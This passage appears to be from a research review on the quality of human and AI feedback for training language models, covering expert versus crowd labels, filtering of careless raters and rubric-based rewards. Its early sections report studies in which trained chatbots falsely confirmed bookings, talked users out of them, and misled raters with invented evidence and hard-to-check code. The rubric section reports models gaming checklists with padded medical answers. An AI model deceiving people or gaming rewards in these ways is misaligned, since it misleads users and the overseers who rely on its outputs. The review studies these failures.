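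The researchers tried two repairs, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations with harmful answers before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter caught most of the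 openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through.

The experiment can show how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not how many people give such ratings. The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of harmful answers, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They didn't run the training with real users because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Sharma and colleagues' study of thumbs-up ratings of Claude suggests that some real users approve of conversations that may harm them, though it doesn't show what a model trained on those ratings would learn. Williams and colleagues obtained similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour wasn't limited to Llama.

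*RLHS* (2025) tests a mitigation in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. In the booking example, a user who had already turned up at the airport would not reward a false confirmation. In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that served users significantly better than training on immediate ratings did, and users stayed highly satisfied. The method depends on simulating the outcome well, which is much harder for a decision whose effects unfold over years than for a failed booking.

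### Paid raters with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges and tasks with known right answers. In one task, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained the models with RLHF, then asked people whether the outputs were correct without telling them which outputs came from before the training and which from after.

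The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes for each question. The ten raters for the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They were neither careless nor unskilled, and they had a much clearer question to answer than a user deciding whether to like a response.

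The reading task used two rewards, one from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from a model trained on general chatbot comparisons. The programming task rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Approval rose with all three rewards, but correctness hardly changed.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
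|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They tried as hard as they had before the training. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

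The trained models' wrong answers had become harder to catch. On the reading task, the models made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to follow but often passed every test a rater wrote. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled raters far less often.

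Even before this training, about four in ten verdicts on the reading task were wrong. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too much to read properly in three minutes. The "correct" answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the raters' rushed verdicts were a proxy for more careful ones. On the programs, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two easiest tests (0.59) than with full correctness (0.49). Skilled raters who are asked the right question can still give a flawed signal if they can't check the answer.

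The evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this effect is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious faults in the reading task. They object that this experiment made misleading people almost the only thing the model could learn. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had also helped lead the study of simulated users.

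During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, the shortened version left out information needed for the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model's input did not include the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

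They then reran the version with the general reward, using a newer language model, complete stories for both models and an instruction to argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model and removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell during training the way it had with the original code. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something else in the original setup, perhaps the older model, must also have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

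Wen and colleagues replied that limiting information was a deliberate and realistic design choice. This is partly fair, since raters often can't check a long document. But their own raters at least had access to the story, and the paper didn't mention that the reward model lacked it. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally avoid such a setup.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, so the raters' errors in the original experiment are still valid measurements of how people judged those models. The programming result also stands for now, but there is some doubt about it because roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have rewarded dense, hard-to-read code. Nobody has yet tested whether raters would still be misled by a model trained with all the information it needed.

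## Expert and crowd labels compared on the same answers

Wen and colleagues could mark their raters right or wrong because each task had a known answer. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers study what expertise adds by comparing experts' and crowd workers' labels for the same items. Both groups answer the same question about each item, so the main difference is who is judging.

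### Two groups judging the same chatbot answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts in the subject judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses these labels to measure how often the two groups disagree.

Each group had only two judges, so a split vote had no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie where the other chose a winner on the other 14.4%. Across the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha settled split votes.

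The experts also disagreed with each other. Across the full dataset, two experts judging the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Some of these differences are probably mild, such as one expert calling a tie and the other slightly preferring one answer. Even so, they contradict MultiPref's stated assumption that judgements don't vary within each group.

Jha also looked at MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. The two groups' verdicts differed on 30.5% of 246 items where each group was unanimous, and they picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups had expertise, yet they picked opposite winners almost as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref.

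Reversals at this rate could arise even if expertise made no difference. Suppose that experts and crowd workers are interchangeable, there are no ties, and every judge picks the better answer 82% of the time. Two judges will then both be right on about 67% of items and both wrong on about 3%. On items where two pairs of judges each agree internally, the pairs will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance.

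A fairer test would regroup MultiPref's labels into mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker. If reversals were much rarer between mixed pairs than between the original groups, the original groups would differ systematically. Jha doesn't report this comparison, so the 9.2% is evidence that changing the judges changes many labels, but not that the experts' labels are better.

### A stable ranking with many reversed labels

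Jha's ranking of the six models was the same with expert labels as with crowd labels. A model's rank depends on its win rate over thousands of comparisons, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out. For example, experts might prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. If crowd workers reverse 50 of A's wins and 42 of B's, 92 labels change, but A still wins 592 comparisons and its win rate falls by less than one percentage point.

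In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. One model led the next by 11.1 points, so these changes were too small to reverse their order. Another pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that those two models would swap places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the resamples.

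With more models, switching judges would probably have changed the ranking. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha calculates an 86% chance that switching judges would change the rank of at least one. With 20 models, a change is almost certain. These estimates assume that each model's win rate shifts independently, which Jha could check against only six models.

### What reversed labels could do to a reward model

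Reversals that cancel out in a ranking can still affect a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement between the groups but didn't train any to test this.

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues suggests that random reversals may do limited harm. A consistent difference between the groups is more serious, and it may not appear in a ranking at all.

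Suppose that two models each write the more accurate answer half the time and the longer answer half the time, and that accuracy and length are unrelated. Experts always choose the more accurate answer, and crowd workers always choose the longer one. Both groups then give each model a 50% win rate, although they disagree on half the comparisons. A reward model would learn to reward accuracy from the experts' labels but length from the crowd's. Chatbots optimised against these two reward models would behave very differently.

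Jha did test another use of individual labels, which is checking how often a language model agrees with people. Developers often do this before using the model as a judge. All three judges Jha tried, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts' majority. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on items where the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first.

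The evidence for this lean is fairly weak. In Jha's planned main analysis, which covered all the items, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them were not clearly different from zero. The judges were also unreliable, reversing their verdict on 24–45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the answers. Jha suggests that the judges may lean towards the crowd because developers train language models mostly on crowd workers' preferences, but hasn't tested this. If the lean is real, a developer who reports that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should also report whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

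### A task where an expert mostly agreed with the crowd

Experts and crowd workers can agree closely when the question is more specific than "which answer is better?" *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Three to six crowd workers labelled each comment in the test set. An expert then labelled 120 of these comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

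The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. With only 120 comments, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 81% to 93%. The expert agreed with individual crowd workers more than they agreed with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between the expert and a worker and 0.47 between workers. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

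Combining several labels explains part of this. If each crowd worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94%. For a task like this one, a company could replace an expert with several crowd workers and lose little accuracy.

The way Hakimi and colleagues asked the question probably helped too. In a pilot, they asked for one overall judgement, and agreement among crowd workers was only 0.175 on a version of kappa. They then split the task into two yes/no questions, which asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure. The two rounds may have differed in other ways, but the clearer questions seem to have made crowd workers considerably more consistent.

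Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They point out that annotators can agree because they all misunderstand a concept in the same way. In the TikTok study, the expert answered the same two questions as the crowd, so a flaw in those questions would have affected both. If the second question led people to label ordinary criticism of immigration policy as hostility, the expert and the crowd could agree on a wrong answer.

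### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and other people differ much more when they judge fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate the style of well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

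The study tested writing from ordinary chatbots given instructions and examples, and from ChatGPT fine-tuned on all of the books by the author it was imitating. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for ordinary chatbots are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, better writing | 27% | 57% |
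| Ordinary chatbot, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, better writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Experts and general readers had opposite preferences between human writing and an ordinary chatbot's, and the difference was highly statistically significant. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers more strongly.

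Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons the writers and a smaller panel of 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Both groups answered the same question about writing quality, but they in effect judged it by different criteria.

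The writers also liked ordinary chatbots' passages less when detection software scored them as more likely to be AI-generated, while general readers didn't mark such passages down. Clichés and similar features of style accounted for about 16% of the effect on writers. Fine-tuning removed most signs of AI writing, which helps explain why the writers changed their preference.

The writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. When they judged the quality of passages by ordinary chatbots, kappa was 0.41 for the writers and 0.08 for the general readers. One general reader's choice therefore barely predicts another's, although hundreds of choices together show a modest preference for the AI. The writers' agreement could come from skill, but also from shared training, since nearly all had attended similar programmes. All the writers lived in the United States and were between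 25 and 35 years old.

Which group's labels are better depends on the target. A literary magazine would probably want the writers' judgements, while a company that sells easy reading to the public might do better with the general readers'. In interviews, some of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI passages began to question how they judged good writing.

### Why more labels don't remove bias

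A label can be wrong for different reasons, and collecting more labels fixes only some of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as the true value plus an error, which they divide into three parts:

error = difficulty of the item + the judge's stable tendency + situational noise.

A judge who knows the right answer may still press the wrong button when tired. A judge without medical training may reject the same true claim about vitamin D every time. An ambiguous sentence may mislead everyone who reads it. Averaging many labels removes the slips, and it also removes judges' individual tendencies if these point in different directions, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

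Mean squared error makes it possible to compare a large, biased sample with a small, more accurate one. It is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, and for the average of n independent judgements it is

bias² + spread²/n.

Here bias is the average error that the judges share, and spread is the standard deviation of individual judgements around their average.

In an invented example, a photo site converts users' likes into estimates of a kitten photo's quality on a ten-point scale. Because people like kittens, these estimates are on average 1 point too high, with a spread of 2. Experts' ratings are on average only 0.2 too high, with a spread of 1. The table compares different numbers of judgements and then varies the experts' bias.

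| Judgements | Bias | Spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 likes | 1 | 2 | 1.0004 |
| 3 expert ratings | 0.2 | 1 | 0.373 |
| 1 expert rating | 0.2 | 1 | 1.040 |
| 3 expert ratings | 0.6 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 3 expert ratings | 0.9 | 1 | 1.143 |

Three experts with a small bias are much more accurate than 10,000 likes. Adding a million likes would barely help, because almost all of their error comes from bias, which contributes 1² = 1 regardless of the number of likes. The likes are more accurate if the three experts' bias is greater than about 0.82. They are also slightly more accurate than a single expert with a bias of 0.2, because one person's rating is so noisy.

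The result depends just as much on the bias in the likes. If users overrate the kitten by only 0.5, the error of 10,000 likes falls to 0.2504, and the site would need five of the less biased experts to get a lower error. A site choosing between the signals therefore has to estimate both biases, for example by asking a random sample of its members the exact question it cares about.

A bias in likes changes a ranking only if it varies between photos, because raising every score equally leaves the order the same. If likes overrate kittens by 1 point and rate ferries correctly, a kitten photo will rank above any ferry photo that is less than 1 point better, even with unlimited likes.

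The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent apart from the shared bias. EyeEm's curators learned their task from the same example photos, so they may have shared more of their errors than strangers would.

In some fields, experts also disagree about what the true value is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, traces these disagreements to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging can't resolve them. If one clinician thinks a chatbot should challenge a distressed user's belief and another thinks it should first build trust, the average of their scores may favour a compromise that satisfies neither, as Krea argued about pictures. A company would have to choose an approach, or say when each applies, before more ratings could help.

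### Sending people the labels an AI is likely to get wrong

Expert time is limited, so developers look for the items where it will make the most difference. The MultiPref paper proposes learning which comparisons to send to people and which to leave to an AI. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar method for companies whose data only their own staff know well.

A language model first labels every comparison using general instructions. The developers train a reward model on these labels and use its scores to find labels that may be wrong. If the language model labelled answer A as better but the reward model scores A much lower than B, the comparison goes to a person. The developers correct the labels, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. They aim to match the quality of fully human labelling with a small share of the human work.

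In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to an initial set barely improved a reward model, while adding carefully curated comparisons improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work over about nine months, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per comparison. The result supports putting effort into curation in general, but the project didn't compare experts with crowd workers.

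Routing can fail when the AI makes the same mistake consistently. If it always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference too, and the faulty labels will look normal, so the items that most need an expert would never reach one. Sending experts a small random sample as well would give the developer a chance to notice the mistake.

It may also be hard to predict where experts and crowd workers will disagree. Using a rule to settle split votes, Jha found that they disagreed on around half of comparisons, at almost the same rate for closely matched models as for widely separated ones. A single expert's verdict may not settle a hard comparison, since two of MultiPref's experts disagreed about as often as they agreed.

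### Filtering out careless users

Another approach keeps users as judges but drops the careless ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody checks how carefully they choose. A company can't test users with questions whose answers it knows, as it can with paid annotators, because users decide what to ask.

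Cai and Li's solution is to show each user pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about half the time. They express this as

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model about 40 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. The method estimates η for each user from this record without looking at the text of the answers.

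Cai and Li kept the 80% of users estimated to be most attentive and trained a language model on those users' choices. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original in four tests, using two sets of prompts and two assumptions about how attentive users are.

| Prompts and users | All users | Top 80% of users |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mostly careful with some careless | 63% | 67% |
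| UltraFeedback, attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3, mostly careful with some careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3, attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

The gains came despite training on less data, but the 400 users in each test were simulated. A reward model chose the answers for attentive users, and careless users' choices were random. Real users also differ in taste. The filter would remove someone who carefully picks the weaker model's answers because they are shorter, since it couldn't distinguish that person from someone clicking at random.

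The filter reduces noise but not shared bias. If the stronger model also flatters more, the users who most reliably reward flattery will seem the most attentive. The method also needs a clear gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the trained model won 59% of the time with or without filtering. Knowing which users were attentive would have raised this to 67%.

### Expert-written rubrics applied by an AI

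Experts can also write criteria for a good answer and have a language model check each answer against them. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a language model judges which criteria each answer meets. Developers can then score any number of new answers without more work from the experts.

For this to work, the judge has to apply the criteria roughly as a doctor would. *Health-SCORE* (2026) summarises HealthBench's own check of GPT-4.1 as the judge on more than 60,000 examples. In five of seven medical themes, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did, and it never ranked in the bottom third. The AI judge's own preferences probably matter less when it checks one criterion, because that is a narrower task than choosing the better of two whole answers.

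*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such checklists into a training reward. Each rubric had 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In one medical example, an essential criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 units (milliequivalents) of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and a less important one required it to explain why a full correction would be risky. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. In the version that worked best, the AI judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

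Training with rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with training on 1-to-10 scores from an AI judge that had no rubric. Language models wrote most of these rubrics from reference answers. A separate test compared human-written rubrics with AI-written ones.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
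| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

On these figures, most of the improvement came from having a specific checklist, and an AI could write one about as well as people could if it had a good answer to work from. By contrast, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that training with human-written rubrics was often significantly better than training with AI-written ones. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear when a company can safely save experts' time by having an AI write the rubrics.

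A more serious weakness appears when a model is trained heavily to score well on a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model to give medical advice, using the weighted sum as its reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that it hadn't trained on, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right.

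When a score adds up points, a model can make up for leaving out a decision by meeting easier criteria. Suppose a checklist for a baby with a fever has ten equal criteria, one of which is to say clearly when the parents should go to hospital. A long answer that leaves this out but meets eight others scores 0.8. A short answer that includes it and meets four others scores 0.5. In the real experiment, the trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

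*MetaRubric* (2026) found that AI judges also sometimes award a high score for a criterion when the answer doesn't contain the required information. Training on these scores then rewards the model for finding phrases that earn this credit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests grouping the criteria to stop easy points from replacing important ones. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the separate physician-written criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, and the score on the detailed criteria rose to 35.0. The untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1, which the paper attributes partly to its cautious answers. An AI judge produced all these scores, so they show how well the answers met criteria that doctors wrote, but not what doctors would think of the answers.
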